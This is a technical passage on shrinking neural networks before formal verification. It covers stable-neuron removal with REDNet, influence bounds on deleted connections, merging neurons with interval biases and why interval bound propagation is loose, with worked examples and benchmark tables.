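In 2023 Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 image classifiers, with about 30 robustness properties for each. They left out properties already known to be false. Each property covers a small box around one image, so REDNet built a separate reduced network for each.

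The pruning method uses CROWN, the best-known back-substitution method, to find stable neurons because it gives narrower ranges than plain intervals. It avoids methods that assume a particular neuron is on or off while computing the bounds. Such an assumption excludes part of the domain, so a deletion based on it could be wrong for the excluded inputs.

On average, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals, and in the best case 95 times fewer. The table gives averages for seven of the 12 networks. Its last column compares the mean running times of the verifier α,β-CROWN before and after reduction.

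| Network | Neurons before | Neurons after | Reduction ratio | Reduction time | Verifier speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 1.55 | 0.14 s | 1.12× |
| CIFAR-10, with skip connections (Resnet4b) | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9 | 0.64 s | 1.27× |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (WideKW) | 6,244 | 567 | 11.0 | 0.28 s | 1.14× |
| MNIST, with skip connections | 71,650 | 7,019 | 10.2 | 0.72 s | 1.73× |
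| MNIST, convolutional (ConvBig) | 48,064 | 3,251 | 14.8 | 0.32 s | 1.66× |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 55,460 | 2,395 | 23.2 | 1.25 s | 2.46× |
| CIFAR-100, large | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8 | 3.50 s | 2.52× |

α-CROWN, a slower method that computes narrower ranges, removed few additional neurons. In the fully connected MNIST network, it lowered the average number of remaining neurons from 992 to 901, but the reduction took 3.1 seconds instead of 0.14. On the largest network, α-CROWN ran out of memory.

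These figures depend on the small domains around single images. Serra and colleagues had looked for removable neurons over the whole range of MNIST inputs and found none in networks trained without a penalty on large weights. Their networks had at most 100 neurons per layer, so the comparison is rough, but REDNet's ratios clearly should not be assumed to hold over a global domain.

### Why verification speeds up by less

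α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competitions of 2021 and 2022, ran on average 1.52 times faster on the reduced networks. Within five minutes per property, it proved 346 of the 359 properties instead of 335. VeriNet, the runner-up in 2021, ran 1.65 times faster and proved 102 properties instead of 81. But 18 of those 21 extra proofs came from two networks whose original form VeriNet could not read. There the gain came from the simpler format, and perhaps not from the smaller size.

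PRIMA, a verifier that may return no answer, ran 1.99 times faster after reduction and proved 98 properties instead of 61. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, it had timed out on every property before reduction and proved 21 of the 48 afterwards. On one CIFAR-10 network, it proved 14 properties instead of 5, but its average time rose from 228 to 282 seconds. PRIMA rules out the wrong labels one at a time and stops at the first one it cannot exclude, so it takes longer when it can exclude more of them.

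The speed-ups generally increase with the reduction ratio because each verification step involves fewer neurons. With a ratio of 1.55, most of the work remains, and the time spent on the reduction offsets part of the gain. But even a ratio of 39.8 made α,β-CROWN only 2.52 times faster, because the difficulty of exact verification comes from the unstable neurons. *SART* (2026) explains that exact verifiers need an on-or-off variable for each unstable neuron but none for the stable ones. With U unstable neurons, the worst case therefore grows as 2ᵁ, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. Removing stable neurons reduces the computation for each sub-problem but leaves U unchanged.

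The gain also depends on the verifier. On the WideKW network in the table, the same reduction made α,β-CROWN 1.14 times faster and PRIMA 5.3 times faster. Zhong and colleagues point out that PRIMA relies on a bounding method whose computation grows with the cube of the layer width. In α,β-CROWN, removing hidden neurons shortens the constraints on the outputs but does not reduce their number. Part of the gain can be lost because convolutions may run faster than the fully connected layers that replace them, and because a verifier may split the problem differently when the network changes.

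### Pruning before semidefinite analysis

Network size matters more in methods that treat all the neurons in one optimisation problem. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compute a region that contains every output a network can produce over a domain. They use semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices, and the matrices grow with the number of neurons. In tests on networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, 10 inputs and 64 neurons per layer, going from two hidden layers to six tripled the number of neurons and raised the average time from 10.8 to 300.8 seconds, a factor of about 28.

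For ReLU networks, they first compute interval bounds and then prune. They delete each inactive neuron's row, bias and column, exactly as for h₂ above, and replace the ReLU of each active neuron with the identity. Only the unstable neurons still need constraints. For a pre-activation φ and an output ϑ, these are

ϑ ≥ 0, ϑ ≥ φ, ϑ(φ − ϑ) ≥ 0

The first two constraints make ϑ at least as large as both 0 and φ. The third allows only ϑ = 0 or ϑ = φ, so the three together describe ReLU exactly. But the optimisation relaxes them, which can widen the computed region. Pruning neurons whose state is already known makes the problem smaller and avoids this loss of precision for those neurons.

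On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this method with interval bounds gave the first output an average range of 182, compared with 373 for α-CROWN. Each bound on an output took about 8.3 seconds, while α-CROWN took 3.1 seconds for a whole network. Adding constraints that link neurons in groups of up to ten narrowed the range to 128 but raised the time per bound to 239 seconds. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from pruning.

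*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes removing inactive neurons as a popular first step before this kind of analysis. It uses α-CROWN to find these neurons but notes that some will remain undetected.

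## Working back from one output

The deletions in the previous section preserve every output of the network. Someone studying a single output, such as the score for "cat", can delete more connections by working back from that output towards the inputs. This method removes connections with no route to the output, then calculates an upper limit on how much each remaining connection can change it.

### Connections with a path to the output

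A connection can affect an output only through a path to that output that avoids stably inactive neurons, which always return 0. The pruning algorithm marks the chosen output and works back one layer at a time, marking every neuron that is not stably inactive and has a non-zero weight into a marked neuron. It then keeps only the connections that lead into a marked neuron from another marked neuron or from an input.

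In this example, the chosen output is y₁ and the network starts with all 17 connections. The neuron g₃ feeds only y₂, so the connections from h₄ to g₃ and from g₃ to y₂ have no path to y₁. Removing them leaves 15 connections. The neuron h₄ stays because it also feeds g₁. Removing the stably inactive h₂ deletes three more connections, leaving 12.

In a fully connected network, tracing paths back from one output rules out very few connections. In the 784–800–800–10 classifier, every hidden neuron has a path to every score, so choosing one score removes only the 7,200 weights that lead into the other nine, or 0.6% of the total. The search is more useful after other connections have been deleted, because a neuron that has lost its last outgoing connection can no longer affect anything, and neither can the connections into it.

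### Limiting the influence of one connection

Most of the remaining connections can change the output, and the next question is by how much. Let D(j) be an upper limit on how far the output can move when the pre-activation of neuron j changes by one unit. For the chosen output, D is 1. For a hidden neuron,

D(j) = s(j) × Σ |w(j→k)| × D(k)

The sum runs over the neurons k that j feeds, and w(j→k) is the weight between them. The factor s(j) is the largest possible slope of the ReLU, which is 0 if j is stably inactive and 1 otherwise. In the example,

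D(g₁) = 2, D(g₂) = 1, D(g₃) = 0

D(h₁) = 1 × D(g₂) = 1

D(h₂) = 0

D(h₃) = 1 × D(g₁) + 1 × D(g₂) = 3

D(h₄) = 1 × D(g₁) + 1 × D(g₃) = 2

Now take a connection with weight w whose source lies between l and u. Its contribution lies between w × l and w × u. To delete the connection, replace the contribution by the midpoint of that range and add this constant to the target's bias. The target's pre-activation then changes by at most |w| × (u − l)/2, which gives the connection's influence bound:

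influence bound = |w| × (u − l)/2 × D(target)

| Connection | Size of weight | Half the source's range | D of target | Influence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ to h₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 each |
| x₁ or x₂ to h₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 each |
| x₁ or x₂ to h₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 each |
| x₁ or x₂ to h₄ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 each |
| h₁ to g₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ to g₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ to g₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
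| h₃ to g₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| h₄ to g₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| g₂ to y₁ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| g₁ to y₁ | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three connections of h₂ have a bound of 0, so the formula again shows that they can be deleted without changing the output. For the connection from h₃ to g₂, the bound of 0.5 is as low as it can be, because replacing h₃'s contribution with 0.5 lowers y₁ from 3 to 2.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. For the connection from h₄ to g₁, the bound is far too high. With the constant 0.5 in place of h₄, the pre-activation of g₁ is h₃ − 1, which is never positive, so y₁ doesn't change.

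The midpoint gives the smallest guaranteed bound on the error, but another constant may give a smaller actual error. Here g₁ is always 0, so replacing its contribution to y₁ with 0 would be exact, while using the midpoint, 0.5, shifts y₁ by 0.5 for every input. But the computed range of that contribution is 0 to 1, so judging from the range alone, using 0 could cause an error as large as 1.

The calculation takes little compute. Finding D for one score of the 784–800–800–10 classifier takes 648,000 multiplications, one for each weight after the first layer, which is about half as many as an ordinary run. Multiplying out the influence bounds then takes a few operations per connection.

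### Why the bounds of several deletions add up

The influence bounds still hold when someone deletes several connections, even though each bound comes from the original network and earlier deletions change that network before later ones.

Interval bound propagation lets each incoming contribution vary independently over its own interval. When a connection is deleted, the constant that replaces its contribution lies inside that interval, so the soundness proof for interval bounds also applies to the edited network. After any number of these deletions, every neuron stays within its originally computed range, and a stably inactive neuron stays off.

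Deleting one connection doesn't change its source's value on a given input, so the target's pre-activation changes by at most |w| × (u − l)/2. ReLU passes on at most the full change, and passes on nothing if the neuron is stably inactive. Each later neuron receives these changes multiplied by its incoming weights, so its pre-activation changes by at most the sum of their sizes. The output therefore changes by at most D(target) times the change in the target's pre-activation. Connections deleted earlier now supply constants, which only removes terms from the sums, so the influence bound from the original network is still an upper limit.

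Let y⁽ᵏ⁾ be the output after k deletions and Bₖ the influence bound of the k-th deleted connection. After m deletions,

|y⁽⁰⁾ − y⁽ᵐ⁾| ≤ |y⁽⁰⁾ − y⁽¹⁾| + … + |y⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ − y⁽ᵐ⁾| ≤ B₁ + … + Bₘ

One can therefore set a tolerance and treat it as a budget. Suppose that y₁ may change by at most 1. Deleting the connection from g₁ to y₁ uses 0.5 of this and leaves g₁ without a path to the output. The connections from h₃ and h₄ to g₁ then have no effect, nor do the two from the inputs to h₄. Deleting the connection from h₃ to g₂ uses the other 0.5 and leaves h₃ without a path, which removes its two inputs as well. Only four of the 12 connections remain, and the network has become

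y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1 + 0.5) + 0.5 = x₁ + x₂ + 2

The influence bounds of the six stranded connections add up to 7, but removing them uses none of the budget. The best connection to delete is therefore not always the one with the lowest bound.

The original y₁ equals x₁ + x₂ + 1 + h₃, so the error is 1 − h₃. It reaches the limit of 1 whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂, which is a large error for an output whose true range is 1 to 3.

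In larger networks, the sum of the influence bounds may reach the tolerance after only a small fraction of the connections has been removed. Suppose that every weight in the 784–800–800–10 classifier had an absolute value of 0.03 and no neuron were stable. D would then be 0.03 in the last hidden layer and 800 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.72 in the first. A connection from a pixel between 0 and 1 would have an influence bound of 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.72 = 0.0108, so a tolerance of 1 would allow the removal of only 92 of the 627,200 connections from pixels. Real weights vary in size, so many connections would have lower bounds than this.

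Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, adds up errors in a similar way for networks that control robots, but by layer instead of by connection. Pruning one layer changes the control signal by at most a constant times the spectral norm of the removed weights (the most that this matrix can stretch a vector). The constant depends on the size of the input, the biases and the norms of the other layers, but not on which neurons are always off. To bound the change from pruning several layers, Shamrai considers pruning them one at a time and adds the bounds for each step.

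The proof has a gap at this point because it uses the norm of the original matrix for a layer that an earlier step has already pruned, and removing a weight can raise the norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of about 1.41, and changing the −1 to 0 raises it to about 1.62. Influence bounds don't have this problem, because D adds up the absolute values of individual weights, and removing a weight can't increase that sum.

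### Bounds that a deletion can invalidate

The argument depends on ranges that treat contributions as independent. Narrower bounds often rely on relations between neurons, which a deletion can break. For example, back-substitution uses the relation between h₃ and h₄ to prove that g₁ is always off. This would suggest that D(g₁) = 0 and that h₄'s contribution to g₁ could safely be replaced by any constant in its range, but the replacement can break the relation used in the proof.

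Suppose the constant is 1, the largest value of h₄. Then

g₁ = ReLU(h₃ + 1 − 1.5) = ReLU(h₃ − 0.5)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₃ is 1, so g₁ is now 0.5 and y₁ rises from 3 to 4. The supposed limit of 0 was wrong because the constant stays at 1 even though h₄ is 0 whenever h₃ is positive. The interval version is still correct, since with D(g₁) = 2 and a constant at the end of the range, it allows a change of up to 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

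Using the midpoint is harmless here, but not in general. If g₁ had a bias of −1.25 instead of −1.5, it would still always be off in the original network. But replacing h₄ by 0.5 would raise g₁'s pre-activation to 1 + 0.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 at the same input and switch it on.

The safe order is to make the exact deletions first, removing g₁ altogether, which changes no output, and then to compute new interval ranges for the smaller network and use those for any approximate deletions. If g₁ stays in the network, one has to check after every deletion that each range used in the calculation still holds.

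### When only the decision matters

If the goal is to preserve the predicted class, the target is the margin between the chosen class's score and its rival's, which is y₁ − y₂ in the example. The calculation of D is the same as before, but starts from the weighted sum for y₁ − y₂. D(g₁) remains 2 and D(g₂) remains 1, but D(g₃) rises from 0 to 1 and D(h₄) rises from 2 to 3, because h₄ now also affects the target through y₂. If a neuron feeds both scores with the same weight, the two weights cancel and its direct effect on the margin is 0.

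Let M be a proven lower bound on the margin between the chosen class and one other class. If the influence bounds of the deleted connections add up to less than M, that margin stays positive for every input in the domain. A classifier with ten classes has nine such margins, and the chosen class is guaranteed to still win if the deletions pass this test for all nine.

Interval bounds put the example's margin between −0.5 and 4.5. The lower bound is negative, so there is no budget, and this test permits only the deletions that are exact anyway. In truth, the margin never drops below 0.5. Since g₁ is always 0 and h₃ − h₄ = x₁ − x₂,

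y₁ − y₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1 + h₃) − (h₄ + 0.5) = 2x₁ + 0.5

Even this exact minimum would not help here, because the lowest non-zero influence bound is also 0.5 and the sum must be smaller than the margin.

One can instead prune first and prove the margin on the smaller network. If the pruned network's margin is always larger than the summed influence bounds, the original margin is always positive. Take the two deletions from the budget above, with a combined bound of 1. They have the same influence bounds for the margin as for y₁. The connections of h₄ to the inputs and to g₃ now stay, which leaves eight connections, and the pruned margin is

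(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − (h₄ + 0.5) = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 − h₄

If x₂ is larger than x₁, this equals 2x₁ + 1.5. Otherwise h₄ is 0 and it equals x₁ + x₂ + 1.5. The minimum is 1.5 in both cases, so the original margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is its true minimum. Interval bounds on the pruned network would give a minimum of only 0.5, which is not enough. The final proof therefore still needs a more precise method, but that method has to handle only eight connections and one unstable neuron.

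The theorem in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* also uses the pruned network's margin to establish that the original network is robust, but it requires that margin to be above 2τ, where τ is the tolerance for each score. In the example, y₁ may change by 1 and y₂ doesn't change, so τ is 1 and the theorem requires a margin above 2. The pruned margin of 1.5 fails this test but passes the one that takes the margin as its target. The theorem also states that if the pruned network's worst margin is provably −2τ or lower, the original network is not robust either.

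*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) applies a margin test to one input of ResNet18, an image classifier with skip connections. The test compares the margin with √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖, where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the total change in the weights and L is meant to limit how fast the scores can change as the weights change. The input passed the test until pruning had removed about 10% of the weights, and its predicted class did not change until 17%. Because L was an estimate and not a proven upper limit, passing the test does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

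### Interval adjoint significance

Afghan and Naumann (2020), in *Interval Adjoint Significance Analysis for Neural Networks*, rank whole neurons by a similar quantity:

significance of v = (width of v's range) × (largest |∂y/∂v| over the domain)

∂y/∂v is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's value. The usual backward calculation of derivatives, run with intervals in place of numbers, gives its range. One forward and one backward run give the significance of every neuron and every input. An earlier method calculated derivatives for each training example and averaged them, which took much more computation.

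The function sin(x₁ × x₂) illustrates the derivative ranges when x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ × cos(x₁ × x₂), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ lies between 0.3658 and 1.5. Both inputs have a range of width 1, so the significance of x₁ is 0.5 and that of x₂ is 1.5.

For y₁ in the example network, h₃ has a range of width 1 and a derivative between 1 and 3, depending on whether g₁ is on, so its significance is 3. The significance is 2 for h₁ and h₄, and 0 for h₂. Unlike D, interval derivatives keep their signs, so opposite effects can cancel. If a neuron raises the output through one always-active neuron and lowers it equally through another, its derivative is 0, while the sum of absolute values counts both effects.

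After ranking the neurons, Afghan and Naumann delete the least significant ones and add the midpoints of their contributions to the next layer's biases. They do not prove a limit on the resulting error, but one follows from the argument for influence bounds. Replacing a neuron by the midpoint of its range changes its value by at most half the range's width, so the output changes by at most half the neuron's significance. We can add these limits for several neurons by treating them as if they were replaced in order from the inputs forward. Every layer after the current one is then still unedited, so the original derivative ranges apply. The total error is therefore at most half the sum of the deleted neurons' significances, for any input inside the box.

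Afghan and Naumann set the bounds of the box to the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data. They tested the method on four image collections, using classifiers with two hidden layers of 500 sigmoid neurons each. The collections included Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a rotated version of MNIST. The table shows the share of test images that the networks misclassified.

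| Hidden neurons removed | MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 90%, then retrained | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Removing half of the hidden neurons barely changed accuracy, even without retraining. A sigmoid never returns exactly 0, so the rule for neurons that are always off would have removed none of them. But these results provide little information about individual outputs, because average error can stay the same while scores change considerably. Retraining also produces a different network, so limits calculated for the original no longer apply. The CIFAR-10 result is also weak evidence, since that network misclassified 48% of the test images before any pruning.

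### Merging neurons with interval biases

Instead of replacing a deleted contribution by one number, one can keep its whole range. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* groups neurons into "merge buckets". A bucket has a value y and a tolerance δ, and it contains the neurons whose computed output ranges lie entirely between y − δ and y + δ. The method deletes these neurons and turns the bias of each neuron k in the next layer into an interval:

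new bias of k = old bias of k + Σ w(i→k) × [lᵢ, uᵢ]

The sum runs over the deleted neurons i, and [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the output range of neuron i. For any input in the domain, the combined contribution of the deleted neurons lies in the added interval, so the new network's outputs include the original output.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, work through a case with five hidden neurons and one output. Three of the neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their weights into the output are 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them changes the output's bias from 0 to

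1 × [0, 0] + 1 × [0, 0] − 5 × [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

The two remaining neurons have the ranges [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and the weights −5 and 1. The range of the output is therefore

[−1.1, −0.9] + [1.4, 2] + [−0.55, −0.45] = [−0.25, 0.65]

The paper gives −0.05 to 0.45 for this last range, which does not follow from its intervals. It later uses the same incorrect range as the bias, which should be −0.55 to −0.45. The error does not affect the general method.

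With the midpoint rule, the bias in this case would be −0.5 and the output could be wrong by at most 0.05. The two methods contain the same information as long as the next step is a weighted sum. They differ once the error passes through a ReLU. In the example network, h₃ and h₄ both lie between 0 and 1, and deleting both with interval biases gives

g₁ = ReLU([0, 2] − 1.5) = [0, 0.5]

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + [0, 1]) = h₁ + [0, 1]

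y₁ = g₂ + 2g₁ = h₁ + [0, 2]

For x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.8, the original y₁ is 2.1 and the new network returns the range 2.1 to 4.1, whose midpoint, 3.1, has an error of at most 1. Adding the influence bounds of the three deleted connections to g₁ and g₂ gives a looser error bound of 2.5, because those bounds ignore that ReLU cuts off most of the range of g₁. The tighter bound requires the network to return a range for each image instead of a single score.

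For the merge to be sound, each neuron's range must be narrow, at most 2δ wide, but the neurons in a bucket don't have to resemble one another. The value y doesn't appear in the new bias, and merging two buckets separately gives the same result as deleting all their neurons at once. The choice of neurons also ignores the weights that follow, so a neuron with a narrow range and a large effect on the output is as likely to be removed as one with little effect.

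The method compensates for this by trial and error. It starts with a target for the share of neurons to keep, searches for the δ that achieves it, and tries to prove the desired property. If the proof fails, it keeps more neurons and tries again, up to the full original network if necessary. The buckets can have fixed values, such as 0 for ReLU or 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, or take their values from the centres of the computed ranges. With ReLU, a fixed bucket value of 0, and δ = 0, the method removes only neurons that are always off, so it adds no error.

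The next table shows the effect of δ on two MNIST classifiers with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, where each pixel could change by 0.005. "Proofs kept" compares the number of images that could be verified on the reduced network with the number on the original.

| δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: proofs kept | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: proofs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
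| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

A larger tolerance δ removes many more neurons in the sigmoid network but makes almost no difference in the ReLU network, where most of the deleted neurons are always off and would be removed at any tolerance. A large δ can even cause the method to keep more neurons. When each pixel could change by only 0.001, the ReLU network kept 31% of its neurons with δ = 0.1 but 28% with δ = 0.01, because the errors from early layers widened the ranges in later ones.

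Results also vary greatly between networks. In three other MNIST classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained and every image could still be verified. In *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, an earlier version of the same work, Ladner and Althoff attribute such differences to how the neurons' outputs are distributed, which varied a great deal even among networks with ordinary training. In the limiting case they describe, a bucket contains every neuron in a layer, so only the intervals vary after that layer and the method becomes plain interval bound propagation.

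The size of a reduced network is a poor measure of success. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* cites another interval method that reduced aircraft collision-avoidance networks to ten neurons, but the resulting output ranges had radii of up to 10¹⁷, too wide to prove anything. The paper's own method kept 61% of the neurons in such a network. It reduced the network once for the whole input set and reused the result on each smaller set the verifier split it into. Average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the reduction.

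The same principle applies to a controller that a program evaluates repeatedly. For a simulated quadrotor that had nearly settled at its target height, the method enlarged the current set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for that larger set. The reduced network was valid for 60% of the remaining evaluations. Whenever the states left the enlarged set, the program returned to the original network.

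Most verifiers are designed for fixed biases, so interval biases have to be encoded in a form they can handle. Elboher and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first replaces the equation for a pre-activation with two inequalities, one using the lower end of the bias interval and the other using the upper end. The second treats the uncertain part of the bias as an extra input with its own minimum and maximum, connected directly to the neuron with a weight of 1.

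Elboher and colleagues also propose a way to check the reduction independently of the program that made it. A checker receives both networks and confirms, layer by layer, that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each bias interval equals the deleted weights times the deleted ranges. A separate proof establishes the property for the smaller network. They present this as work in progress and have not yet measured how long such proofs are or how long they take to check.

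## Why the bounds are often too wide

In the example network, y₁ always stays between 1 and 3, but interval bound propagation gives a range of 1 to 5. Bounds that are too wide can prevent deletions, because a neuron that never switches can look unstable and a connection with no effect can have a large influence bound. Part of the problem comes from the arithmetic, and more precise methods can reduce it. Another part comes from the input domain or the network itself, and even knowing the exact range of every neuron would not justify more deletions there.

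### Dependence between neurons

Interval bound propagation labels g₁ unstable because it treats h₃ and h₄ as independent, with no record of which values occur together.

The pre-activation of g₁ is h₃ + h₄ − 1.5, and at least one of h₃ and h₄ is 0 for every input, so

h₃ + h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1

The pre-activation therefore never exceeds −0.5, but interval arithmetic adds the two maximums and gives an upper bound of 0.5. With this looser bound, pruning for y₁ keeps five connections that cannot affect it: the two into g₁, the one out of g₁, and the two from the inputs to h₄, which would have no path to y₁ without g₁.

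It also distorts the ranking of connections, because the useless connection from h₄ to g₁ has a higher influence bound than the one from h₃ to g₂, which does affect y₁. Deleting the connections with the lowest bounds first will therefore remove the useful connection before the useless one.

The range of g₂ is too wide for the same reason. Its source h₁ reaches 3 only when both inputs are 1, and h₃ is then 0. The sum of h₁ and h₃ never exceeds 3, but its computed maximum is 4. This excess adds 1 to the upper bound of y₁, and g₁ adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bound is 5 instead of 3.

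Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the loss as a formula for networks without activation functions. If the inputs have radius r and two layers have the weight matrices W₁ and W₂, then

exact radius = |W₂W₁| · r

interval radius = |W₂| · |W₁| · r

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices before removing the minus signs, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Interval arithmetic removes the minus signs from each layer's matrix before multiplying, so those contributions add instead. For example, without ReLU, h₃ + h₄ would be (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 0, which has an exact radius of 0, but interval arithmetic would give a radius of 2.

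The two formulas agree for every input box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, but they can represent far fewer functions. The condition is strict even if negative weights are allowed. For two layers with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, under this condition we can choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² entries of W₂W₁, and these determine the rest. With d = 100, that is 199 signs out of 10,000.

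ReLU loosens the bounds further, because even the smallest box around its outputs can contain combinations of values that no input produces. In a small example classifier from Mao and colleagues, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but the interval bounds allow it to score as much as 0.6 above.

### Depth and width

The errors multiply from layer to layer because each layer multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights. Take fully connected layers of 800 neurons, 784 input pixels with a radius of 0.02, and weights that all have an absolute value of 0.03. Suppose also that every pre-activation range is centred on zero, so that ReLU cuts it in half. The pre-activation radii are then

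layer 1: 784 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.47

layer 2: 800 × 0.03 × 0.47/2 = 5.6

layer 3: 800 × 0.03 × 5.6/2 = 68

layer 4: 800 × 0.03 × 68/2 = 813

A neuron looks unstable when the radius of its range exceeds the distance from the centre of that range to zero. By the fourth layer, the centre would have to be above 813 or below −813 for a neuron to count as stable, so almost none would.

Some of this growth may be real. For random weights, one can calculate how much is not. Let two layers without activation functions have n neurons between them, and draw all weights independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The average absolute value of a normal variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Between one input and one output there are n paths, and interval arithmetic adds up their absolute values:

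interval: n × (2/π) × σ₁σ₂

In the exact calculation, the n products have random signs and mostly cancel. For large n their sum is close to a normal variable with standard deviation √n × σ₁σ₂, whose average absolute value is

exact: √(2n/π) × σ₁σ₂

Dividing the exact value by the interval value gives √(π/(2n)), or about 1.25/√n. For n = 500 this is 0.056, so the interval range is about 18 times too wide. Mao and colleagues, who call this ratio the tightness of the bounds, derive a formula for any n and get the same number. The ratio does not depend on σ₁ or σ₂, so scaling the weights down does not make the bounds proportionally tighter.

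Tightness falls exponentially with depth. In a network with six weight matrices and hidden layers of 500 neurons, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the intervals are at least 5,700 times too wide. In a wide ReLU network with two layers, the tightness is about √2 times higher than without ReLU, because about half of the neurons are off, which leaves fewer paths.

Training can considerably change how tight a network's bounds are. Mao and colleagues measured this tightness for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. One method, PGD, trains on images altered to mislead the network and uses no interval bounds. Another, SABR, computes interval bounds for a small part of the permitted box.

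| Training | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 |
| Interval bounds on the whole box | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 |
| Interval bounds on the whole box | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

Interval training penalises wide computed ranges, which pushes the network towards weights whose paths have matching signs. The bounds become nearly exact, but accuracy is 18 to 27 percentage points lower than with PGD. Among interval-trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at 7 layers. Widening the network kept raising that share, but by progressively smaller amounts.

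An ordinary network's intervals will probably resemble those in the PGD rows. A tightness of 0.001 means the computed output range is about 1,000 times too wide, even for inputs very close to one image. The intervals are much tighter in the early layers, so most of the neurons that plain intervals can prove stable will be there.

### The size of the input domain

A large domain can leave few neurons stable even if every range is exact. Kumar and colleagues showed this on an MNIST classifier with only 20 hidden neurons by letting every pixel vary from 0 to a maximum α and raising α step by step. They used mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the true minimum and maximum of each pre-activation, so loose bounds cannot explain the loss of stable neurons in this table. An activation pattern is one combination of on and off states that some input produces.

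| Maximum pixel value α | Always off | Always on | Unstable | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 64 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 458 |

For α up to 0.001, every neuron is stable and the network reduces to one weighted sum per output. At α = 1, which covers all greyscale images, only three neurons can be removed. These boxes all start from a black image, and the network is tiny, so the numbers will not carry over to other classifiers. When Kumar and colleagues placed boxes around images of digits, larger boxes again had fewer neurons that were always off and more activation patterns.

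The last column also shows how strongly neurons depend on one another. If 17 neurons could switch independently, they would produce 2¹⁷ = 131,072 patterns, but only 458 occur. Interval arithmetic does not use this dependence when it combines the neurons' ranges.

Nearly the whole volume of the global domain is noise, outside the range of real digits. If one picks each of the 784 pixels at random between 0 and 1, their sum averages 392 with a standard deviation of √(784/12) ≈ 8.1. The upper limit of 320 that Serra and colleagues took from the MNIST images is almost nine standard deviations below that average. A neuron that switches on only for bright noise is still unstable over this domain. More precise arithmetic cannot make it stable, because its true range includes positive values, so the noise has to be excluded from the domain.

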